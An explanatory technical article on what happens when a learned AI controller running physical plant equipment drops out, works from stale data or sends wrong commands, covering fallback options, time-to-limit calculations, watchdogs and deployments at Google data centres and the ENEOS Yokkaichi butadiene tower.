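# What happens when an AI controller running physical infrastructure drops out, goes silent or sends bad commands

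## How a learned controller is connected to a plant

A learned controller is a control program that gets its rule for choosing commands from data, or from trial and error in a simulator, rather than from an engineer who writes it by hand. Such controllers have run the cooling of data centres and part of a chemical plant, and in November 2026 a large manufacturer of control systems began to sell AI functions as a standard part of its main product. The network link to a learned controller may break, its software may keep working from old measurements, or its commands may be wrong. How much such a failure matters depends largely on the conventional equipment around the controller and on where engineers connected it.

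### Feedback control

Nearly all industrial control relies on feedback. For example, a tank of water might have to stay at 60 °C, heated by steam that flows through a valve. A sensor measures the water temperature, and a controller compares it with the target, called the setpoint, and adjusts the valve based on the difference. The cycle then repeats. Valves, pumps, fans and other devices that act on the process are called actuators. The controller can correct a drop in temperature without information about its cause, which could be cold weather, extra inflow or weak steam.

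The usual rule for turning that gap into a valve movement is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, traces it to a proposal by Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. If e is the setpoint minus the measurement, the controller's output u at time t is

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

The proportional term reacts to the present error. If the water is 3 °C too cold and Kp is 2% of valve opening per degree, the term adds 6% to the valve opening. The integral term adds up past error, so a small but persistent shortfall eventually moves the valve far enough to correct it. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. Engineers set the constants Kp, Ki and Kd when they tune the loop. A loop like this works well with one measurement and one actuator but, according to Yokogawa, less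 well when several outside disturbances arrive together or the target keeps changing, and operators then often end up moving the valve themselves.

### The layers of a plant

NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term operational technology for programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as industrial control systems and building automation. In most plants, these systems are arranged in layers.

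The bottom layer consists of sensors and actuators. Above them are the local controllers, conventional on-site equipment that runs the PID loops. In a chemical plant, the local controllers usually belong to a distributed control system (DCS), which also provides the operators' screens and alarms. The next layer up, supervisory control, works more slowly and determines the setpoints. Its established form in the process industries is advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends new setpoints to the PID loops in real time. This lets the plant run closer to its limits.

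The safety system is separate equipment that shuts the process down when a hard limit is reached, whatever the controllers command. Interlocks block an action, such as starting a machine, unless certain conditions hold. Operators watch the screens, answer alarms and change setpoints. When they distrust a loop, they switch it to manual and position the valve themselves.

This arrangement is useful because the lower layers can run without the upper ones. A local controller can keep holding its last setpoint without a supervisor, and the safety system can act without either of them.

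### Choosing setpoints or moving valves

Yokogawa distinguishes AI that proposes setpoints to an operator, AI that enters the setpoints itself, and AI that sets the manipulated variable, often the position of a valve. The first only gives advice, so the plant loses no control function if it drops out. Only in the other two arrangements does a learned controller control the plant.

Suppose a learned controller sets the water tank's setpoint to 60 °C and then loses its connection. The local controller keeps comparing the measured temperature with that setpoint and correcting the difference, so the water stays at 60 °C. The plant may lose some efficiency, and the old setpoint may eventually stop suiting the conditions. For example, a cooling-water temperature that was right for a cool night can be too warm for a hot afternoon.

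Now suppose that the learned controller moves the steam valve directly, and the connection breaks with the valve 40% open. If the valve stays there, nothing compares the temperature with the target any more. When colder water flows in, the tank keeps cooling until a person, another controller or the safety system steps in. Losing a learned controller that moves the valve matters more than losing one that only supplies the setpoint, because it breaks the feedback loop.

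The second, less obvious reason is that companies put learned controllers where conventional control has performed poorly, since they have little cause to put one on a valve that a PID loop already handles well. There may therefore be no good automatic fallback. The fallback is whatever takes over once the learned controller is gone, which could be a fixed output, a conventional controller, a shutdown or a person. Two deployments, one in cooling and one in chemicals, show the difference.

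### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and the AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended energy-saving changes to the operators of Google's data centres. The operators learned from it (to spread the cooling load over more equipment, for example) but told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, August 2018) describes its successor, which no longer needed operators to carry out the recommendations. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected a snapshot from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy consumption, and the software picked the actions that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It sent them to the data centre, where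 the local control system checked them and carried them out.

Gamble and Gao call this direct control, meaning that no person approved each action. The commands still passed through a conventional control system on site, so the arrangement is much closer to a learned supervisor than to a learned controller that operates the valves itself, although Gamble and Gao do not list the individual commands.

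They name eight safety mechanisms:

- Continuous monitoring checks that the AI control system does not violate the safety constraints.
- Automatic failover moves to a neutral state if it does violate them.
- Smooth transfer prevents sudden changes to the cooling system during a failover.
- Two-layer verification tests the actions twice, first against a list of constraints that the data-centre operators defined and then, on site, against the local control system's own constraints.
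- Constant communication runs between the cloud software and the physical infrastructure.
- Uncertainty estimation removes actions in which the software has low confidence, out of billions of possible ones.
- Rules and heuristics, the ordinary on-site automation, serve as the backup when the plant leaves AI control.
- Human override is available at all times and supersedes any AI action.

Most of this list concerns wrong commands and the return to conventional control. Only the constant communication concerns a broken link. The failover that Gamble and Gao describe responds to a violated constraint. They do not say how long the data centre waits for a missing command before it treats the connection to the cloud as lost, or define the neutral state. A lost connection presumably led to the same backup rules.

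The efficiency lost by falling back is easier to estimate. According to the developers, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the period before AI control grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months. They had deliberately confined the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability. A data centre that returned to its old rules would have lost the remaining savings, but its cooling would still have run automatically.

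### The butadiene tower at Yokkaichi

The chemical example has no such cushion. Butadiene is a raw material for synthetic rubber, and a distillation tower at Yokkaichi in Japan separates it from substances with similar boiling points. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR when the trial began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The liquid in the tower has to stay at a steady level to protect the product's quality, and staff also want to heat the tower with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or snow can upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Staff had tried and failed to automate the two valves involved, using both the DCS and advanced process control. Operators therefore adjusted both valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's 2026 article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which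 was sponsored by the AI's supplier, Yokogawa.

The team built a simulator of the plant and trained the controller there instead of on the tower. It used reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and learns which of them earn the highest score. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology jointly developed the algorithm, FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming). Engineers then checked the trained model against live data and past operating data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong. They also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not readily explain the model's behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training. For the next six months the model only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.

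From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI controlled the two valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Fixed rules limited what it could do, and the existing alarms, interlocks and safety systems stayed active. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the test from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

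A revised model took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, and ran through the following year. Temperatures at the site differ by about 40 °C between summer and winter, and the composition of the feedstock varies from day to day. The companies report that over that year the process stayed stable and used about 40% less steam than under manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced the plant's formal adoption of the system in March 2023. By 2026 the system had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and according to Sakura without problems related to the model. This account is good evidence that the system is still running but weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because it comes from a customer speaking at the vendor's user conference, in an article that the vendor paid for.

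The plant's staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation if something goes wrong. For these two valves, normal operation meant an operator making adjustments every 15 minutes. Based on the published description, then, the fallback at Yokkaichi is manual operation, not automatic control as in the Google arrangement.

Operators taking over from the AI would also not be running the tower the way it does. One of them says in the customer story that the AI can operate two valves at the same time and a human cannot. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, then head of Yokogawa's products division, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*, a 2023 interview, that once the AI was in place "the operator did not need to do anything". The plant wanted this benefit, but it also means that the operators, who are the fallback, no longer practise the task every day. Yokogawa's 2022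 announcement mentions planned responses to an AI malfunction but gives no details.

### Dropout, silent failure and bad commands

A learned controller can fail its plant in three ways, and they call for different defences.

In a dropout, commands stop arriving at the plant, for example because the server that runs the model crashes or someone cuts the cable to the cloud. At Yokkaichi, the DCS would receive no new valve positions. A simple timer on site can detect the fault because the signal is missing.

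A silent failure raises no alarm because the controller or its data appears to be working but no longer follows the plant. For example, the reading of the liquid level in the tower may freeze at its last value while the real level rises. The model still receives a number and returns a plausible valve position on schedule, but that position no longer responds to the real level. The typical cause is stale data, which are measurements or commands that remain in use after they have stopped updating.

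A controller can send harmful commands even when the connection works and the measurements are current. An unusual feedstock might create conditions the model never encountered in the simulator, causing it to close a valve it should open. A faulty software update or an intruder could have the same effect. Timers and checks on the age of the data don't protect against this, so another layer has to check the command itself or catch its consequences.

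These types of failure overlap somewhat, because a controller working from a frozen measurement will eventually send a command that is wrong for the plant. The remedies still differ. Restoring the measurement fixes that kind of silent failure, but a controller that sends bad commands when its data is good should not regain control of the valves until someone has found the cause.

### Direct control in 2026

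Putting a learned controller on a valve was once a research project, but plants can now buy one. Yokogawa (2023) launched a reinforcement learning service for edge controllers, small industrial computers that sit next to the equipment. Tanoguchi gave the service's shortest control cycle as 0.01 seconds. An operator can take over a task that needs a decision every 15 minutes, as at Yokkaichi, but nobody can take over one that needs a hundred decisions a second. At that speed, the fallback has to be another machine or a shutdown.

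Yokogawa took the larger step on 19 November 2026, when it put on sale a release of CENTUM, its main control system, that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) adds that the AI runs as a block inside the field control station, which also runs the ordinary control loops, and that operators follow it on their usual screens like a PID loop. AI agents write that French news site and no person reads the articles before publication, so this detail needs confirmation. If it is right, the AI would not depend on a link to a distant cloud, but a fault in the station could take out both the learned controller and the conventional loops.

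Le Fil IA also reports that Yokogawa has deployed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. This figure is the size of the market for the new function, not the number of plants that use it.

Xinhua's *深度智控* (2026) profiles Shendu Zhikong, a Chinese company founded in 2018 that sells closed-loop AI control for data centres, semiconductor factories and energy plants. Closed-loop means that the software acts on the equipment as well as analysing it. The company reports an efficiency gain of 22% to 28% in a test at an internet company's data centre. It has since expanded into South-East Asia and the Middle East, and its investors include the oil company Saudi Aramco. These are the company's own claims, and the profile does not give the number of sites under closed-loop control or explain what happens at those sites when the software stops.

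Much industrial AI still recommends settings without applying them. In November 2026 the German chemicals group Evonik described a system, in use at its sites in Marl and Antwerp, that draws on more than a million simulated operating scenarios to recommend efficient settings within seconds. It has cut steam consumption per unit of product by around 6% in its first applications. The recommendations appear on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to follow them. If the dashboard went blank, the plant would keep running under its existing controls, and operators would still choose the settings.

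AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, appear in 2026 mainly in this supporting role. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) relays the control-system maker Emerson's claim that its new agents help operators resolve issues faster. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a company announcement from September, describes agents that detect production problems early and help staff deal with them. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. In research, *little m* (Li, 2026) presents an agent that works at an earlier stage, drafting the mathematical models behind process control. Its evaluation covers the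 quality of those drafts, not their performance in a running plant.

Learned controllers directly control some plant equipment in 2026, but in the well-described cases they run particular units, and conventional automation runs the rest of the plant. Their use could still grow considerably. Tanoguchi estimated that around 50% to 70% of control points run without manual intervention, while admitting that no accurate survey figures exist. The remaining points involve the kind of work for which ENEOS chose a learned controller, and they are also where a plant is least likely to have an automatic fallback.

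### Reported outages

The published accounts of the Google and ENEOS systems do not describe an outage. Gamble and Gao list automatic failover among their mechanisms but do not report a case in which it acted. According to the ENEOS accounts, no one took over manually during the 35-day test. For the years since then, there is only Sakura's assurance about the model, which does not cover a crashed server, a lost link or a faulty level sensor, any of which could take the AI out of service.

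These accounts are not strong evidence that outages are rare, because they come from the developer, the vendor and a satisfied customer. A company also has little reason to publicise a control fault that operators dealt with before it did harm.

Most of what can be known about such outages therefore comes from conventional automation, which has a much longer history of broken links, frozen signals and hurried handovers to operators. Some of this knowledge applies to learned controllers almost unchanged, because a valve that stops receiving a signal behaves the same way whichever program stopped sending it. It applies less reliably to bad commands. A PID loop has three constants and a known formula, so an engineer can usually work out in advance how it will misbehave, which is much harder to do for a learned rule.

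## What a plant does when the commands stop

Engineers have to decide in advance what a valve, pump or fan does when its commands stop arriving. The device can hold its last command, go to a preset position, follow a plan that the controller sent earlier, or take commands from a local controller. The best choice depends mainly on how quickly the process drifts towards a limit when nothing corrects it. A large tank may take an hour to reach its limit, while a pole balanced on its end falls in a second or two.

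### Four responses to a missing command

Holding the last command is the simplest response, because the equipment only has to store one number. The process doesn't change suddenly, and it stays roughly where it was as long as the conditions around it don't change much.

A preset is a position that engineers chose when they designed the plant, such as fully open, fully closed or a moderate value. Many control valves use a spring to reach it. Compressed air moves the valve against the spring, and if the air fails, the spring pushes the valve open or shut. Engineers pick the direction that does less harm. A fuel valve on a furnace usually springs shut, and a cooling-water valve usually springs open. For example, the laboratory data centre in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, by Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, had liquid-cooled servers and a valve that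 fails open, so that a fault in the valve would not cut off the cooling water.

The spring in a fail-safe valve moves the valve to its preset position only when air or power is lost. If a learned controller crashes while the local control system and the air supply keep working, the valve still receives a steady signal and the spring does not move it. The local equipment has to detect that commands have stopped, usually with a watchdog timer, and then send the preset position. A plant full of fail-safe valves may therefore still have no safe response to the loss of its learned controller.

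With a stored plan, the controller sends a list of future commands in every message. If the next message does not come, the actuator works through the list, which requires some memory and computing power. The controller needs a model that predicts how the process will behave, and the stored commands will be less suitable if that prediction is poor.

Of these responses, only a local controller takes account of what the process does after the commands stop. It also needs the most equipment, and someone must first get it working, which nobody had managed for the two valves at Yokkaichi.

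### Time to limit

The time to limit is the time from the loss of control until a process variable reaches a value it must not cross. The watchdog's delay, the fallback's action and the time the process takes to respond must all fit within it. It is easy to estimate if we assume the actuator holds its position and the disturbance is a single step. The formula depends on whether the process settles by itself, accumulates or is unstable.

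The temperature of the steam-heated water tank described earlier settles by itself. If the valve freezes and the incoming water turns colder, the temperature falls quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches a new resting value. If x0 is the starting value, xs the resting value and τ (tau) the time constant, the distance still to go shrinks as

xs − x(t) = (xs − x0) · e^(−t/τ)

After one time constant the process has covered about 63% of the distance. Setting x(t) to the limit xL and solving for t gives

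time to limit = τ · ln[(xs − x0) / (xs − xL)]

If the tank starts at 60 °C and has a resting value of 50 °C and a time constant of 20 minutes, it cools to its lower limit of 55 °C in 20 · ln 2, or about 14 minutes. If the resting value is 56 °C, it never reaches the limit, and operators can wait for a repair. The first step for a process that settles is therefore to work out whether its resting value lies beyond the limit.

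A tank that a pump empties at a fixed rate is an accumulating process. Its level has no resting value, because any difference between inflow and outflow keeps adding up. The level moves in a straight line, so

time to limit = distance to the limit / rate of change

For a tank with a cross-section A, that is A times the change in level, divided by the difference between inflow and outflow.

In an unstable process, a small deviation produces a larger one. A pole that leans slightly falls faster the further it leans, and in some chemical reactors heat speeds up a reaction that gives off more heat. The deviation d from the balance point grows as d0 · e^(t/τ), which gives

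time to limit = τ · ln(dL / d0)

where d0 is the deviation at the moment of the loss and dL the deviation at the limit. With a time constant of 10 seconds, the deviation grows tenfold in 10 · ln 10, or 23 seconds. Because of the logarithm, extra room buys very little time. Doubling the distance to the limit doubles the time for an accumulating tank, but adds only 7 seconds here. No fixed position of the actuator can rescue such a process, since something has to keep correcting it.

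### A worked example

A tank with a cross-section of 20 square metres holds water to a depth of 2 m. The level must stay between 1 m and 3 m, so the tank can gain or lose 20 cubic metres. Water flows in at 0.05 cubic metres a second, and a pump removes it at the same rate. Then the pump stops receiving commands, and the inflow rises to 0.055 cubic metres a second.

| What the pump does | Net flow (m³/s) | What happens | Time to limit |
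|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 0.05 m³/s | +0.005 | Reaches 3 m | 4,000 s, about 67 minutes |
| Stops | +0.055 | Reaches 3 m | 364 s, about 6 minutes |
| Doubles to 0.10 m³/s | −0.045 | Reaches 1 m | 444 s, about 7 minutes |
| Follows a local level controller | 0 once corrected | Level stays in range | No limit reached |

Holding the last command gives eleven times as long as stopping the pump. The pump nearly matched the inflow when the commands stopped, so the held value was only slightly wrong. A stored plan that assumed a steady inflow would give 67 minutes, the same as holding, and a different plan would do better only if the controller had known that the extra water was coming.

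Holding does much worse if the commands stop at a bad moment, because it preserves whatever the controller was doing, including a correction that should have ended seconds later. Suppose the controller had just doubled the outflow to bring down a brief peak in the level, and the level was back at 2 m when the link broke. The pump then keeps removing 0.10 cubic metres a second, and the tank reaches its lower limit in about 7 minutes. With a preset of 0.05, the pump's normal rate, it would have taken 67 minutes.

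The option that takes longest to reach a limit is also not always the safest. If the tank holds something toxic and running it low only trips the pump, an engineer might reasonably prefer reaching the lower limit in 7 minutes to overflowing in 67. The choice depends on whether anyone will be there to act within the hour.

### Holding and zeroing

Control theorists have studied a related problem, in which a network loses some of the commands at random. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the two simplest ways to handle a missing command, which are for the actuator to apply zero input or to repeat the last command. Schenato showed that neither is always better, even for a process with a single variable. Repeating can do worse even though the right command now is probably close to the right command a moment ago.

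That process follows the rule

x(k+1) = a · x(k) + u(k)

where x is the deviation from the target, u is the control input and k counts the time steps. If a is greater than 1, the process is unstable. Each message has the same probability p of getting lost, independently of the others. Schenato measured performance by a cost that adds up the squared deviation and the squared input over all future steps, each with its own weight, and then tuned the controller separately for each remedy to make that cost as low as possible.

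When control effort costs nothing, zeroing always wins. With w as the weight on the deviation and a starting deviation of 1, the lowest achievable costs are

zeroing: w / (1 − p·a²)

holding: w · (1 − p²·a²) / (1 − p·a²)²

For a = 1.2, w = 1 and half the messages lost, the mean squared deviation is about 3.6 with zeroing and 8.2 with holding. If the deviation is 1, a command of −1.2 brings it to zero in one step. If the next message is lost, zeroing keeps the process on target, while holding applies −1.2 again and moves the process to −1.2, further from the target than where it started. To avoid this, the controller has to give much weaker commands when the actuator holds. Schenato's best gain for holding was −0.375, against −1.2 for zeroing, so the process also takes longer to recover once messages get through.

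Holding the last command works better than setting it to zero when the control design penalizes effort heavily and message losses are moderate. The best commands are then small and change slowly, so the last one is still nearly right and repeating it gives a smoother input. As losses approach the highest rate at which control is possible, zeroing works better again, because long runs of missing messages leave an old command in force for too long. Many plant loops move their valves slowly, so holding would probably work better for them as long as few messages go missing.

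The highest tolerable loss rate in this one-variable case is 1/a² for both remedies, or 69.4% when a = 1.2. Above that rate, no controller of this type can keep the process stable.

The variables in this result measure deviations from normal operation, so zero input means the normal setting, not a closed valve or a stopped pump. In the tank example, zeroing in Schenato's sense means applying the preset of 0.05 cubic metres a second. Stopping the pump would be a large and badly chosen input, so the paper does not support shutting everything off.

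The result also has limited bearing on long dropouts, because Schenato assumed independent losses and left bursts for later work. The widespread assumption of zeroing in the research literature is weak evidence in its favour, since Schenato thinks researchers chose it mainly to simplify the equations. *Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss* (Casbolt, Jones and Esnaola, 2019) gives that reason for adopting it. The paper covers plants in which each actuator has its own link, so one valve can lose its commands while another still receives them. It proves that control is always worse, by a measure like Schenato's, if the controller gets no confirmation of which commands arrived. Without confirmation, the controller predicts the effect of actions that never took place. A learned controller that takes its own previous command as an input could go wrong in the same way.

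### Pendulum experiments

Mager, Baumann and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Control Goes Wireless*, tested the effect of lost messages on real equipment. They used an inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a cart that a motor drives back and forth along a short track to keep the pole upright. The controller ran on a separate wireless device and used a fixed formula based on a model of the pendulum rather than a learned one. When a command failed to arrive, the motor held the last voltage.

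The researchers used an update interval of 20 milliseconds and made both devices discard messages at random, so both measurements and commands were lost. The pendulum stayed upright even when each device discarded 75% of the messages it received, although control got worse as losses rose. Mager and colleagues say the pendulum stayed up partly because the update interval was short. Losing half of the messages at 20 milliseconds is comparable to losing none at 40, and the controller could still balance the pole at intervals of up to 50 milliseconds.

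Schenato's limit supports the same conclusion. For an unstable process with time constant τ and an update every T seconds, a equals e^(T/τ), so the highest tolerable loss rate is e^(−2T/τ). If τ is 10 seconds, a controller that sends commands every second can lose up to 82% of them, while one that sends them every 10 seconds can lose only 14%. A loss percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the update interval and the speed of the process.

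In another test, the devices discarded up to 40 messages in a row every 10 seconds. A burst of 40 lost messages left the motor without a new command for 0.8 seconds. The pole tipped away from vertical at increasing speed, consistent with the exponential formula. When messages resumed, the controller raised the voltage to its maximum of 10 volts, and the pendulum usually took 1 to 2 seconds to return to a safe state. How far the pole tipped depended on its position and the voltage when the burst began. The tank had the same problem when a hold was badly timed, but over a much longer period.

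These experiments are good evidence that a fast, unstable process can survive a poor connection. They provide little evidence about a learned controller that crashes and stays down, because every interruption ended within a second. For a plant, the longest gap between commands is a more useful figure than the average loss rate.

The same group also ran an experiment that more closely resembles a supervised plant. Each of five pendulums, two real and three simulated, had a local controller that kept its pole upright, and the network only coordinated the positions of the carts. The carts moved together while coordination was on. When it was switched off, the real carts drifted back and forth out of step, but every pole stayed up.

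### Sending the plan ahead

A stored plan can bridge a short gap better than a single held value, because its commands follow the expected changes in the process. *Design of a Networked Controller for a Two-Wheeled Inverted Pendulum Robot* (Music, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) tests this on a balancing robot built from a Lego kit and controlled over office Wi-Fi. Every 35 milliseconds, the controller used a model to predict the robot's next few states and sent a list of commands, one for each state. If a message was missing or late, the robot used the command for that moment from the last list it had received.

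The robot stayed upright through three lost messages in a row, which meant at least 140 milliseconds without a measurement update. It wobbled more with the wireless controller than with an onboard one. Over ten trials of a driving test, the typical tilt error was about 1.1 degrees (0.019 radians), compared with about 0.7 degrees (0.012 radians) for the onboard controller.

When a plan runs out, something has to take over. In *Remote Tube-based MPC for Tracking Over Lossy Networks*, Umsonst and Barbosa (2024) add local control for this purpose. Their remote controller sends a plan of 20 steps, which lasts 0.4 seconds. If no usable message arrives in that time, a simple on-site controller steers the process to a steady state. A second local loop runs throughout and corrects for unforeseen disturbances.

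They tested the scheme in simulation on a cart and pole, with loss rates from 0% to 90%, against an earlier method that had a stored plan but no local loop for disturbances. The new scheme followed its target more closely at every loss rate. In the realistic simulation, the earlier method's remote controller always reached a point where it could find no plan that respected the limits when loss rates were 40% or below. This happened less often at higher loss rates, the opposite of what Umsonst and Barbosa had expected. They suspect that the simple local controller handled the pole's real behaviour better than the more complex remote one, so heavy losses helped by leaving the local controller in charge more often. This is only a simulation of one process, but it suggests that a fallback doesn't always perform worse than the controller it replaces.

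The controllers in both studies calculated their plans from equations describing the process, and neither was learned. A controller trained by reinforcement learning typically returns one command for the present measurements. To get a list of future commands, engineers would have to use a simulator to predict the measurements after each command and feed them back to the controller. The Yokkaichi team had a simulator of its tower, so this is possible in principle. Any error in the simulator would affect the planned commands, with no measurement to correct it until the link came back.

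### How fast a data hall heats up

Data centres are the best-known users of machine learning to control cooling, and researchers have measured what happens when cooling fails there. The usual rule of thumb, given in slides from Uptime Institute's *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023), is that a data centre can tolerate a cooling failure for minutes rather than seconds. *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency* (2025), a call for research from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, puts the time for air-cooled halls at one minute or more, and often several, before servers have to slow down.

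Without cooling, a hall accumulates heat roughly as the tank accumulates water. The temperature rises at a rate equal to the surplus heat divided by the thermal mass, the heat needed to warm the air and equipment by one degree. In *Characterization of Transient Air Temperatures in a Data Center Following Chiller Failure*, Sundaralingam, Joshi and colleagues used this kind of energy balance to estimate the average temperature rise after a real pump failure in a section with ten racks of servers. Denser halls therefore overheat sooner. A company study reported in Mission Critical's *Maintaining cooling in a hot crisis* found that a typical data centre with 5 kilowatts of equipment per cabinet would overheat and shut down within three minutes of a power outage, and sooner at 10 kilowatts.

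A cooling failure at the hosting company Hosting365 developed more slowly, but staff still couldn't fix it in time to keep the servers running. According to Data Center Knowledge's *How Much Time, Once the Cooling Fails?*, a short circuit in one cooling unit blew a fuse that the other chillers depended on. The hall began to warm by about 2 °C a minute. At that rate, a hall that starts at 22 °C reaches 40 °C in nine minutes. Parts of this one were above 40 °C within 15 minutes. Staff found the fault within 10 minutes and had the chillers running again within 20, but by then servers had begun to shut down and staff had turned off the rest to protect them.

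Liquid-cooled servers have far less time, because coolant flows over a small plate on each chip and little else absorbs the heat when the flow stops. Alkharabsheh and colleagues switched off both coolant pumps in a rack and timed how long the chips in the hottest type of server took to throttle, or slow themselves down to avoid damage.

| Load on the processor | Coolant at 45 °C | Coolant at 20 °C |
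|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 s | 34 s |
| 25% | 56 s | 82 s |
| Idle | 305 s | 353 s |

The load mattered much more than the coolant temperature. The chips also drew more power as they warmed (6% more at full load with the warmer coolant), which added slightly to the heating until throttling reduced it.

All of these times are for a loss of cooling, and losing the learned controller is usually much milder. If a supervisor like Google's drops out, the pumps and fans keep running, and the effect depends on how far their settings are from what the hall needs. Suppose a hall would warm by 2 °C a minute with no cooling, and the current settings still remove 90% of the heat. Only a tenth of the heat is left to warm the hall, so it warms by 0.2 °C a minute and takes 90 minutes instead of nine to gain 18 °C. In practice it would probably take longer, since warmer air gives up more heat to the cooling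 coils, and the hall's temperature may level off before it reaches a limit. The short times apply if losing the controller also stops the equipment, or if the controller's last command stopped it.

Local controllers can close even the remaining gap. Hackenberg and Patterson (2016), in *Evaluation of a new data center air-cooling architecture*, describe a hall in Dresden where separate conventional loops set the fan speed and the cold-water valve. When they switched off one of four cooling units under a load of 288 kilowatts, the other three carried the load, with their fans at 84% of full speed instead of 62%. Such loops need electricity, and Hackenberg and Patterson note that backup generators take around 10 seconds to start. That is nearly half the time available to a server that throttles after 23 seconds. For very dense halls, they advise putting at least the cooling controls on battery-backed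 power. According to ASHRAE, data centres typically have no battery backup for chillers and pumps.

Even a measured time to limit depends on where the temperature sensor is. In *Experimental Analysis of Chiller Cooling Failure in a Small Size Data Center* (2018), the servers' built-in sensors gave a time 42% shorter than separate sensors did when a barrier enclosed the cold aisle, and 12% shorter when the aisle was open. In *Chip to Chiller Experimental Cooling Failure Analysis of Data Centers*, Alissa, Nemati and colleagues (2016) found that enclosing the aisle gave the servers more time according to one kind of sensor and less according to the other. An engineer who uses such a figure to set a watchdog's delay needs to know which kind of sensor produced it.

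ASHRAE wrote that nobody had published data on how fast the coolant may safely warm when cooling fails for the newest high-density processors. The chips that Alkharabsheh and colleagues tested in 2017 had a rated heat output of at most 160 watts, and ASHRAE wants tests at up to 1,000 watts per chip. It invited bids for that work by December 2025, and the work would start in April 2026 at the earliest.

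## How the plant detects a silent controller or old data

A timer is enough to detect a dropout, but a silent failure is much harder to detect. In January 2019, a controller on the European power grid used frozen measurements for 44 hours.

### Heartbeats and watchdogs

A heartbeat is a signal that a controller changes on a fixed schedule to show that it is still running. It is usually a counter that goes up by one, or a bit that flips between 0 and 1. A watchdog in the local equipment uses it as follows:

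1. The learned controller sends a new heartbeat value, say every five seconds.
2. The local controller compares it with the previous value and, if the two differ, sets a timer back to zero.
3. If the value has not changed, the timer keeps running.
4. When the timer reaches its limit, say 15 seconds, the local controller stops using the learned controller's commands and starts the fallback.

The watchdog timer has to run in the local equipment, because a timer inside the learned controller would stop if the controller crashed. The watchdog also has to check that the heartbeat value keeps changing. The last value stays in memory after the controller stops sending, so a check only for whether a value is present would keep passing.

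### Timestamps, sequence numbers and quality flags

A timestamp records when a sensor took a measurement or when the controller calculated a command. The receiver subtracts it from the current time to get the age of the data, and rejects anything too old. The sender's and receiver's clocks have to agree. The timestamp also has to come from the original source, because a gateway that puts its own time on every value it passes along makes an hour-old reading look new.

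A sequence number goes up by one with each message. If message 41 follows message 38, two are missing, and if 38 arrives twice, the second is a copy.

A quality flag is a label, such as good, uncertain or bad, that a sensor or communication device attaches to a value. For example, a temperature transmitter with a broken wire can mark its reading as bad, and the controller can ignore that reading.

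| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and watchdog | Crashed program, dead server, broken link | A controller that runs but repeats an old command |
| Timestamp | Old measurements and commands, long delays | A frozen sensor whose reading gets a new stamp each time |
| Sequence number | Lost, repeated or out-of-order messages | New messages with old contents |
| Quality flag | Faults that the device can diagnose itself | A sensor stuck at a plausible value |

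### A live heartbeat with an old answer

The heartbeat and the commands often come from different parts of the software. Suppose one process sends the heartbeat every five seconds and another runs the model every five minutes. If the model hangs, the first process keeps running, so the local controller still receives a normal heartbeat. It may also keep receiving the last command, each time with a new sequence number.

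*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for hotel air conditioning in which one program runs the five-minute clock and is the only one that communicates with the building's control system. The learning components have no timers and respond only when that program calls them. A heartbeat from the clock program would therefore not show the state of the model. During development, 78 of 104 air-conditioning units reported that they were active while the software left their command empty. Tests caught the mismatch, which could not have affected any room because the controller has so far only logged its recommendations.

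A controller can also go silent while working correctly. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that ran the cooling plants of a university and a multi-purpose commercial building. In some cycles, its safety constraints contradicted each other and ruled out every possible action, so it produced no command.

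The controller should raise the heartbeat counter only after it has read new measurements, run the model and produced a valid command. It should also send the timestamp of the measurements it used, so that the local controller can reject a new command based on old data. A read-back check compares the command with the valve's reported position to detect commands lost on the way. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a study of home heating, cites an earlier test of advanced controllers in a commercial building, where failures often came from communication errors between programs rather than from the control algorithms.

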